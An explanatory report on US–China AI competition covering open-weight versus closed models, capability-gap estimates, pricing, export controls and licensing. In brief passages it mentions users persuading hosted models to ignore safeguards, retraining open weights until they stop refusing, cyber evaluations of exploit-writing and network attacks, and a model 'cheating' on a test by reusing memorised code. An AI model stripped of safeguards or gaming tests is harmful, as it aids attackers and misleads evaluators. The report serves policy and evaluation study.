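# How US–China AI Rivalry Affects Public Access to Advanced Models and Oversight of Powerful Systems

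## The two model industries and the kinds of access

The United States and China supply nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, but their companies have mostly released them in opposite ways. American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep their models on servers they control and charge people to use them. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have mostly put their models online for anyone to download. The downloadable models are somewhat weaker. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put their average lag behind the best closed models at four months in May 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported a later estimate of up to nine months for Chinese models.

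Both countries now have large exceptions. In November 2026 the Chinese company Alibaba kept its newest flagship model to itself, and on 1 December Amazon released a new model for download. By then the US government had briefly restricted foreigners' use of two American models, and the Chinese government had proposed requiring export licences for the strongest Chinese models.

### Tokens, weights, compute and distillation

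Most of the models at issue are large language models, programs that write text or computer code by repeatedly predicting the next token. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, defines a token as "a word or meaningful part of text". Developers also bill by the token, usually charging more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written for its Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. A job in which the model reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000 therefore costs 30 cents. The same job would cost 60 cents on a rival model that had the same rates but needed twice as many tokens, so a low price per token does not guarantee a low price per task.

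A model's predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that set how strongly it responds to each part of its input. Training starts with weights that predict badly and adjusts them over trillions of tokens of text until the predictions improve. The result is a file that anyone can copy. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, as weights are usually called when counted. Willison (2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes. Someone with that file and enough machines can run Kimi K3 without further dealings with Moonshot.

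Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to adjust a model's weights, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). It rises with the size of the model and the amount of training text, so it is a rough guide to both cost and ability. Luong puts the American company xAI's Grok 4 at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max at 1.5 × 10²⁵, a ratio of about 33 to 1. These were the largest figures for each country in 2025. According to estimates in ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), no released Chinese model had passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 20 October 2026.

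Measuring by training compute can make a Chinese model look smaller than it is, though. Many Chinese developers use mixture-of-experts designs, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. Kimi K3.1 Pro activates 104 billion of its roughly 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, less than 4%, so training it took far fewer operations than its total parameter count would suggest. Its ranking would differ considerably depending on whether regulators counted operations or parameters.

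Distillation transfers ability from one model to another without copying weights. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a second model to imitate its answers. Luong notes that DeepSeek did this with its own R1 model to give smaller, cheaper models some of R1's reasoning ability. An industry letter that Microsoft (2026) posted in August defends distillation as common practice and distinguishes it from unlawful extraction from closed models.

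The dispute between the two countries is about that kind of extraction. Keeping a model's weights private doesn't stop others from collecting its answers, and American developers accuse Chinese ones of doing so on an industrial scale. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny it. Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, takes the problem seriously but doubts that distillation (training one model on another's answers) could alone have brought Kimi K3 so close to the best American models.

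### Hosted, gated and open-weight access

*Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford brief on Chinese models (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), describes a range of release, from models only their developer can use to models anyone can download.

Three kinds of access matter most here. With hosted access, people use a model through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another, while the weights stay on the provider's servers. Gated access is the same arrangement for approved users only. An open-weight model has weights that others can download, run and alter.

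| | Who can run the model | Who sees its use | Who can change its safeguards | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The developer or its cloud partner; customers send requests | The provider | The developer | The developer, at any time |
| Gated access | As with hosted access, but only approved users may send requests | The provider | The developer | The developer, for everyone or for one user; a government may also demand it |
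| Open-weight model | Anyone with a copy and enough hardware | Whoever runs that copy | Anyone with a copy | Nobody, once others have copies |

Safeguards here are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Users sometimes persuade a hosted model to ignore them, but the developer can watch for this and fix the weakness. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that with open weights, a user can retrain the model at little cost until it stops refusing, and the developer has "no undo button".

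Governments can also prompt developers to restrict access to their models. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of its most powerful models, according to *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, an Associated Press story carried by Boston 25 News. The restrictions were later lifted.

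Many people who use an open-weight model never download it. Moonshot sold Kimi K3.1 Pro through its API from 23 October 2026 and published the weights in early November. Customers who still use Moonshot's API have the same privacy as users in the table's first row, since Moonshot's servers receive every request, but they can leave Moonshot and use the same model elsewhere.

A download also comes with a licence. Moonshot lets people use, modify and redistribute K3.1 Pro, but a company that resells it as a service and bills more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement. Such terms bind companies that worry about being sued, but Özcan and colleagues doubt that they stop anyone else. They cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work despite a licence that forbade military use.

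People use "open source" more loosely. Strictly, the term requires a developer to release the training code and data as well, so that others could rebuild the model from scratch, and few developers do. Chinese state media generally use it to mean open weights, as People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) acknowledges.

### Who releases what

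OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their leading models private. Amazon (2026) classes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 as closed, and Metro Libre describes Google's models as proprietary. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, xAI had one of the top closed models in December 2025. The reasoning is commercial. Training a frontier open-weight model in 2026 costs an estimated $200 million, according to Takshashila's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026), and most American firms recover such costs by charging for use.

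American developers have released open-weight models throughout. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI all did so in 2025, though the newsletter Understanding AI judged none of these models as good as the best Chinese ones. Meta sells the use of Muse Wonder by the token and also has an open-weight model called Muse Spark Open. The latest American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 65.4 on Amazon's own software-engineering test, ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro at 58.6 but well behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 85.3. American open-weight models therefore still fall some way short of the best models that American companies sell access to.

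Among Chinese developers, start-ups publish their model weights most consistently. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that Moonshot put the model's weights on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Amazon's comparison lists Z.ai's GLM 5.3 as open-weight, and in July Chan described DeepSeek's latest model as downloadable. Luong lists MiniMax, another start-up, among the leading open developers.

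The large Chinese companies have been less consistent about releasing model weights. Baidu argued for closed models for years and then published the weights of its Ernie 4.5 series. Tencent released a preview of its Hy4 model in August 2026 under a permissive licence and has promised the weights of the finished version, according to *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지* in the Korean outlet OhmyNews.

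Alibaba is the most important exception, because its Qwen models are the most downloaded open-weight family in the world. It had long sold its strongest line, Max, only as a hosted service. In August 2026 it said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, a first for the Max line, but three months later it launched Qwen4-Max without publishing the weights. According to The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals*, the company said smaller open-weight versions would follow soon. In the United States, Google and OpenAI have also published the weights of lesser models and sold access to their best ones as hosted services.

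The main dates so far:

- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1, an open-weight model that Luong describes as near the frontier.
- June 2025: Baidu publishes the weights of Ernie 4.5, a reversal that Meinhardt and colleagues call a U-turn.
- August 2025: OpenAI releases open-weight models alongside its hosted ones.
- June 2026: The US Commerce Department asks Anthropic to shut foreign nationals out of two models.
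- 27 July 2026: Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.
- 16 October 2026: China's commerce and science ministries publish draft export controls that cover the country's most advanced models.

### Three questions, and what counts as an effect

The rivalry might change what people pay for AI, who can use it, and who supervises it, and a change that improves one of these can worsen another. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a ranking by the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists Qwen4-Max at a low price of $1.50 per million tokens read and $4.50 per million written, but Alibaba controls the servers and can cut a customer off. Kimi K3 is free to download, but that is only useful to people with somewhere to run a 1.56-terabyte model. The Commerce Department's request in June concerned who could use Fable 5, regardless of what they were willing to pay.

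On all three questions, an effect of the rivalry means a difference from what would have happened without it, which is harder to establish than a trend. According to IT之家, OpenAI charged $10 and $50 per million tokens for GPT-6 Astra and charges $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic made the same cut between Claude Fable 5.1 and 5.2. Cheap Chinese models may have forced both companies to cut prices. But two American companies that sell similar products to the same customers would probably watch each other's prices even if China had no AI industry.

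Domestic conditions are also enough to explain price cuts in China, without any rivalry with the US. Moonshot priced K3.1 Pro a third below K3, which had come out a few months before. It has plenty of competition at home. Osawa, in *China's AI Model Race Is Just Getting More Crowded*, describes three big companies from other parts of the technology industry joining the field. Tencent is selling Hy4 at half its list price until the end of the year. Luong adds that Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software and that Beijing subsidises their use of models.

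Technical progress also cuts prices, since a model that does less arithmetic per token is cheaper to run. Luong links Chinese developers' work on efficiency to their shortage of advanced chips, as do Meinhardt and colleagues, and American export controls have partly caused that shortage. Some of the savings may therefore result from the rivalry, through export controls rather than competition for customers.

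It is hard to tell how much the US–China rivalry has caused changes in either access or supervision. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute Baidu's change of course to the success of other permissively licensed models, many of them Chinese. The commerce ministry justified the October draft by the danger of misuse, while an analyst quoted by the Associated Press saw it as a response to Western restrictions on technology. If the ministry's account is right, Beijing might have written much the same rules without a rival.

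## How far open-weight models trail the closed frontier

Estimates made in 2026 put the best open-weight models two to eight months behind the best closed ones. To estimate the gap, evaluators give both kinds of model the same tests, find when closed models first reached the open-weight model's level, and count the time since then. The result depends heavily on which tests they choose and what they accept as the same level.

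### From points to months

The best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to the research group Epoch AI. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch compares models using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) into one number. OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the index, and GPT-5.5, released eight and a half months later, scores 158.2. To calculate the 2026 average, Epoch took the best open-weight model available on each day and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better.

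A model's score is uncertain, partly because it depends on which benchmarks are included. To test whether a gap was significant, Epoch recalculated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the closed model in at least 5% of the resamples, which is a generous standard. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average gap grew from four months to six.

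Epoch measured an average gap of 8 points. At a pace of about 15 points a year, that is a lag of a little over six months, which is closer to the stricter figure of eight months than to four.

Open-weight models can fall further behind in ability while their lag in months stays the same, because the pace of progress changes. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the index. That is 24 points above GPT-5's score fifteen months earlier, or a gain of about 19 points a year. At that rate, a four-month lag would equal more than 6 points.

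The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), borrows its method from exam marking. CAISI (2026) treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI uses test results to estimate each model's ability and each task's difficulty on the same scale. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and every 400 points of additional ability multiplies its odds of success by ten. In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 points and DeepSeek scored 800. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek has a 50% chance of solving. CAISI found that DeepSeek performed at the level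 of GPT-5, an American model released about eight months earlier.

CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, while Epoch compares closed models with open-weight ones. The distinction mattered little while China's strongest models were downloadable, but it could matter more now that Alibaba has kept the weights of Qwen4-Max private.

In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open-weight models trailed closed models by four to seven months in hacking skills, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The figures, from AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, don't cover other skills. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and reverse engineering. It also had them attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, a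 32-step job that it thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It measured the gap as the difference in release dates between an open-weight model and the closed model with the most similar results.

### One model, several answers

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and which closed model it matches depends on the test. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2 and its cyber ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) matched GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, using the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models on a mix of hard benchmarks.

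| Test | Closed model at a similar level | Its age when GLM-5.2 came out |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding results | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | 2 months or less |
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Nearly 7 months |

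The developer's own figure is the most favorable to GLM-5.2. CAISI disputed it because GLM-5.2 scored well below even Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test that CAISI wrote. AISI considers its network result weaker evidence than its results on short tasks, because it has fewer networks to test on and cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or has lost track of a long plan.

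### Kimi K3 and the autumn models

Moonshot's Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July, though much less in hacking than in general ability. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested its cyber skills but did not estimate the gap in months. K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, while the best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* linked this weakness to the disputed charge that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models.

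*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put K3 95 days behind the closed frontier in general ability when its weights came out, using Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. By the same method, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, because it had matched Claude Fable 5.1. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, since the lag keeps growing until a better open-weight model comes out. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, about three months further back than K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese one.

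The cyber gap looks wider again for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it six to seven months behind closed models. It completed three of 13 attack scenarios in tests by the security company Irregular, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). That was still Irregular's best result for an open-weight model.

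In one November test, however, two open-weight models matched or beat all five closed models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes how an Israeli firm, A Security, planted 14 flaws in each of several web applications and had models look for them. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, with none from Anthropic, and they included Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, neither of which was its maker's strongest. The result shows that open-weight models can be good enough for a well-defined security job, but it is weak evidence of how far they trail the closed frontier.

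It's also unclear whether the gap is closing. Epoch's general estimate rose by a month, while AISI's cyber estimate fell. In June, Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) extrapolated the trend in the Artificial Analysis index and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't trust this projection, because the average gap across 18 separate benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's figure for the gap was 93 days.

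The nine-month lag that Tom's Hardware reported in November is a projection. It starts from a Mozilla estimate of three to six months and assumes that tighter chip controls and better defences against distillation will slow Chinese developers.

### What can mislead

Developers can tune a model to well-known benchmarks, which raises its score more than its ability. The benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report put V4 Pro about two months behind the American models. CAISI, which chose its tests before seeing any results and included some that were not public, found a gap of eight months. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks more generally and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

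Private tests may instead understate what Chinese models can do. To keep their questions secret, testers often run these models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. CAISI guarded against this by running the models on its own cloud servers and checking that it could reproduce some of the developers' published scores.

Memorized training data can help a model even on a new test. When Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs, GLM-5.3 used code it had memorized in training in roughly 80% of the successful runs that the company examined. Irregular has seen closed models do this too, so this casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the gap between open and closed models.

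User-preference leaderboards such as Arena rank models by which answers people like better. In July, Kimi K3 beat both Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's front-end coding tests, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Front-end coding produces the parts of a website that users see, so an attractive page will win votes. K3's poor showing at hacking came within days of that result, and the two are compatible because they measure different things.

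An overall score also hides large differences between skills. GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on CAISI's competition mathematics test, about the same as GPT-5.5 at 98.7%, because both were close to the maximum score. On PortBench, the private software test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GLM-5.2 got 41.7% and GPT-5.5 got 78%. An average that gives a lot of weight to easy tests will make the gap look small. Epoch AI found open-weight models about seven months behind on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly.

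Scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index are hard to compare over time because the company changes the tests behind it. In June, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had 51 points and the closed leader, Claude Fable 5, had 60. In late November, Tom's Hardware reported 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, also Chinese, and 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The Chinese score was lower because Artificial Analysis had added benchmarks on which Chinese models did relatively badly, including one for how often a model makes things up, and not because the models had become worse.

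All of these measures leave out closed models that only their developers can use. Leading American developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons, so Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low. This makes no difference to customers, but it could matter a good deal to a government trying to judge how far ahead American laboratories are.

Two models with the same score can cost very different amounts to run. On tasks that both solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro, about 45 times less. The price gap also depends on which American model DeepSeek is compared with. CAISI compared it with GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, and found DeepSeek anywhere from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive, depending on the benchmark.

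Closed models' scores also depend on how much computing the user pays for. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi points out that Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis index only at its highest setting. One step down, it ties with its closed rivals at 62.

### Prices and scarcity

The gap limits what a developer can charge for a closed model. For 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 came out, no open-weight model matched its general ability. Then Kimi K3.1 Pro became a substitute, at least for work that resembles the benchmarks. Anthropic can still charge extra for whatever its newer models do better, but a shorter gap gives it less time to do so. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think this already matters commercially. They judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the coding and agentic tasks (jobs a model carries out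 in many steps on its own) that generate Anthropic's annualised revenue of more than $65 billion.

The gap also limits how long withholding a closed model keeps its abilities scarce. AISI describes it as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools without the safeguards. The relevant gap is in the dangerous skill itself, which for hacking has lately been four to seven months. The practical gap may be even shorter for attackers, because a weaker model that always helps may be more useful to them than a stronger one that often refuses. CAISI measured American models' hacking skills with some of their safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on, while GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit-writing tasks.

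In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen, so AISI cautions that past gaps may not predict the next one. By October, though, GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six versions of the browser whose users had not yet received the fixes. Bogaart and colleagues put the cost at about $1,000 per version. This was a different test from the one Kimi K3 failed in July, so it does not show exactly when open-weight models will match April's closed ones, but it suggests that defenders should not count on much more than six or seven months.

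## Why Chinese developers publish weights and how American ones responded

Chinese developers publish model weights mainly because it wins them users and computing power that they could not get by selling hosted access alone. The Chinese state encourages this, and the developers also compete with one another. American controls on chip exports have strengthened the case for publishing but probably did not create it. American companies have released their own open-weight models in response, while keeping their best models private.

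### What a developer gains

A company that sells only hosted access can serve only as many customers as its own computers can handle. Moonshot reached that limit in July 2026 and stopped accepting new subscriptions within days of launching Kimi K3, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. A week later, it published the weights, which let other companies run the model on their own machines. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, counted seven companies selling access through the marketplace OpenRouter that same day.

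Chinese companies also have much less to spend on computing. Luong cites estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google together invested at least $350 billion in AI in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies. Even if a higher estimate of $98 billion for China is right, the four American companies invested more than three times as much. The bottleneck seems to be advanced chips rather than data centre space, since data centres in several provinces that subsidise their electricity were running at only 20–30% of capacity.

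Publishing weights also gets a new company noticed. Moonshot kept its first model, Kimi 1, closed, and so few people used it that the company decided to publish the weights of later models, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*. Hardly anyone in the United States had heard of Moonshot until programmers found those later models cheap and effective. Some customers would never send confidential data to a Chinese company's servers but will run a Chinese model on their own servers. They still have to trust the developer's training, and James Landay, a Stanford computer scientist, warned in Scientific American that outsiders may not know what is in such a model.

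Attention can also help developers raise money. MiniMax, which became known for its widely downloaded models, raised $619 million when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and its shares doubled on the first day. Luong interprets this as a sign of investors' confidence in open models, though MiniMax also makes a popular video generator.

The evidence is more mixed for the idea that free models sell cloud services and hardware. Alibaba is China's largest cloud provider, and people who adapt a free Qwen model need somewhere to run it. But Alibaba has also tried to win cloud customers by offering its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud. The clearest hardware example comes from an American company, Nvidia, which designed Nemotron 3, an open-weight model it released in March 2026, to run on its own chips. Start-ups like Moonshot have only subscriptions and API access to sell, so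 a free model helps them only if enough users would rather pay them than host the model themselves.

The Chinese state's support for open-source AI is easy to document, but its effect is hard to measure. China's 2017 AI plan, 2021 five-year plan and August 2025 AI+ Initiative all promoted open-source platforms. Luong reports that governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have invested millions in open-source AI. They aim to spread AI through the economy and depend less on foreign software. Epoch AI's database held 32 Chinese open models in 2022 and 337 in 2025, while the American total rose from 213 to 622. But official encouragement did not persuade every developer, since Baidu defended closed models for years under the same policies.

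Competition within China is probably another reason, though companies rarely cite it. In *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*, Chen described Moonshot's release of K2 in July 2025 as an attempt to keep an edge over rivals such as DeepSeek. When one start-up gives away a strong model, others have to offer something clearly better before they can charge for a closed one. Companies can also build on the models their rivals publish. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, adapted one of Alibaba's Qwen models to write video captions, and the result was the most downloaded model on Hugging Face in late 2025.

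### Did American chip controls cause the openness?

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted China's access to the advanced chips used to train and run large models. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, looked for signs that such measures pushed Chinese developers towards open models. They counted forks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A fork is a copy of a project that a programmer makes in their own account, usually to use or change it.

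The researchers studied the weeks around four American policy events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which funded American chipmaking, and the export rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. For each group of projects, they calculated

Δ = (average forks per project in a given week) − (average forks per project in the week before the event)

They did this separately for Chinese and American activity. Forks of projects related to language models rose by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese group and by 0.012 in the American one, or about one extra weekly fork for every seven projects and every 83 projects, respectively. The study's main result is the difference between these increases, 0.131. To check that Chinese programmers weren't just becoming more active on GitHub, the researchers made the same comparison for projects unrelated to language models and subtracted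 the result. The gap was widest around the export controls that directly limited access to advanced chips.

The study's method of assigning countries is seriously weak. It has no data on where each programmer was, so it counts every fork created up to hour 17 of the day as Chinese and every later one as American. GitHub's timestamps are in Coordinated Universal Time. If the researchers used them unchanged, the cut-off falls at about 2 a.m. in Beijing and in the early afternoon in New York. The "Chinese" group would then include forks created during most of Europe's working day and much of the American morning.

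Forks also measure what programmers copy, whereas the claim about chip controls is about what companies publish. Chinese programmers copied American open models in large numbers too, so a rise in forks could reflect demand for open models from any country. A popular release in the same weeks would have raised the count as well. Jin and colleagues claim only that the controls and the forks are associated.

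They also found that after the 2022 controls, Chinese researchers wrote more papers, relative to Americans, on ways to use less computing power, such as compressing models. This fits the idea that scarcity changed what Chinese researchers worked on. But the comparison uses the number of these papers, not their share of each country's output, so the general growth of Chinese AI research could explain part of the rise.

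Meta's record shows that a company can publish weights without facing a chip shortage. It helped popularize open-weight language models with Llama in 2023, when it was one of the world's largest buyers of computing power. A shortage also doesn't always lead a company to publish. Moonshot, a new company in 2023, began with a closed model even though the first chip controls were already in force. According to Interconnected, it switched to publishing weights because the closed model had failed to attract users.

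China's domestic reasons for supporting open-source software predate the chip controls. In the early 2000s, the government paid for Red Flag Linux, an open-source operating system meant to replace Microsoft Windows, and in 2020 Chinese technology companies and state-linked bodies set up a foundation to promote open-source software. Jin and colleagues themselves note that both countries had policies in favour of open-source AI before the chip controls tightened. Still, China's wish for independence from foreign software is partly a response to American power. Huawei developed the open operating system OpenHarmony after US restrictions cut it off from parts of Android. The rivalry could therefore have encouraged openness even without the chip controls.

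Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, told Scientific American that limited computing power makes open release more attractive to Chinese companies but doesn't fully explain why they do it. His view fits this evidence best.

### Two feedback loops

Luong's March 2026 paper for the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission argues that openness now sustains itself through two feedback loops. In the digital loop, a developer publishes a model, others adapt it and share their versions, and developers use what they learn to build better models, which attract more users. In the physical loop, factories, warehouses and robots use AI and produce data about their work. Companies use the data to improve their models, which can then take on more of the work.

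Small models connect the two. A factory that wants to spot faulty parts can take a small open-weight model, train it further on pictures from its own production line, and run it on modest hardware, so it doesn't need a frontier model. Luong concludes that American chip controls, which target the training of very large models, do little to slow the physical loop.

Some evidence supports the digital loop. Jin and colleagues used scores from a public leaderboard to compare 189 official American and Chinese releases with 1,792 versions that other people had adapted from them. The best adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, especially among small models. The method makes the adapted versions look better, because it picks the best of a large number and relies on public tests. The study also doesn't show how often the original developers used these improvements in their next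 models.

The case for the physical loop relies more on argument and less on evidence. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where AI inspection, using data from high-definition cameras, cut repair rates by 20% and saved more than 1 million yuan a year. The factory benefited from using AI, but Luong does not say that it used an open-weight model or that its data reached a model developer. Companies have good reason to keep such data to themselves. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, complained in 2025 that China's high-quality data were "fragmented and scattered", and Chinese law restricts the sharing of personal data.

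### Kimi K3 as a test case

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights by 27 July, as promised, so it was the only seller for eleven days. In *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI describes the model as the first open one with 2.8 trillion parameters and concedes that it trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Like the later K3.1 Pro, K3 uses only a small part of its network for each token: 16 of 896 groups of parameters, called experts, or 104 billion parameters according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026).

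Even so, all 2.8 trillion parameters must fit in memory. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models. Few people or small companies own that much hardware, so most users will have to rent access from Moonshot or a cloud company.

Large cloud companies are also the ones the licence restricts. Moonshot AI allows anyone to use, change, share and sell K3 free of charge, with two main conditions:

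- A company that sells access to language models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use of K3 if it and its affiliates have revenue of more than $20 million over any 12 months.
- A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K3".

The $20 million in the first condition applies to the whole corporate group's revenue, not just its income from K3. A cloud company that earned $1 million from AI models and $50 million from data storage would need an agreement. A bank of any size that ran K3 only for its own staff would not need one, because both conditions exempt internal use. The first condition also exempts companies that build K3 into a specific app feature without giving customers real control of the model.

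The licence for Kimi K2, a year earlier, had only the rule about displaying the name. Moonshot added the other rule when it had a model that cloud companies badly wanted to sell. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", since nearly every company that resells models exceeds it, and expects Moonshot to take a share of their revenue. Moonshot can then be paid for its model even when it runs on other companies' chips. But the US government can block a contract with a Chinese company more easily than a download.

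### How the United States responded

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 presented open models as important to American leadership in innovation. According to Luong, it also proposed national marketplaces for computing power because large companies control most of the big chip clusters. These marketplaces could help smaller American developers compete with Chinese ones, but eight months after the plan, Luong still found no American effort that matched the scale or coordination of China's.

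OpenAI responded more directly. In August 2025 it released two open-weight models called gpt-oss, its first since GPT-2. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open models. Luong places the release among the American moves that followed DeepSeek's success, and the timing supports that. The models gave developers an American alternative for work that did not need OpenAI's strongest models, which the company continued to sell only as a hosted service.

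Chinese competition had nearly the opposite effect on Meta. The company published two versions of Llama 4 in April 2025 but held back the most powerful, Behemoth, and by the end of the year there were reports that its next model would be closed. Luong writes that one reason was concern that Chinese laboratories, particularly DeepSeek, had used Llama to speed up their own work. Meta has since released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and now keeps some models open and others closed, much as OpenAI and Google do.

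The government's own programme has a narrower purpose. On 7 August 2026, the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative to produce open-weight models for science, starting with Genesis-Science-1. The department's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains that its laboratories want models they can run on their own machines and keep unchanged for years. A hosted model cannot guarantee that. The work includes updating old scientific software and managing long simulations.

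The department describes the programme as a way to increase the supply of American open-weight models, but its announcement doesn't mention China. Its partner, the American start-up Arcee, has built a model of 400 billion parameters, a seventh of K3's total. Arcee is responsible for finding the computing power and training the model, while government scientists supply materials and test the results (Arcee AI, 2026). If it works, Genesis-Science-1 could replace Chinese models in American laboratories. It is less likely to appeal to a software company in Brazil or Indonesia that wants a cheap general-purpose model.

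Funding may also limit what the programme can do. The programme is part of the Genesis Mission, a wider federal effort to speed up research with AI. The Mission's director, Darío Gil, told FedScoop that funding was holding it back (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). As of late November, Congress had not passed the Mission's 2027 budget.

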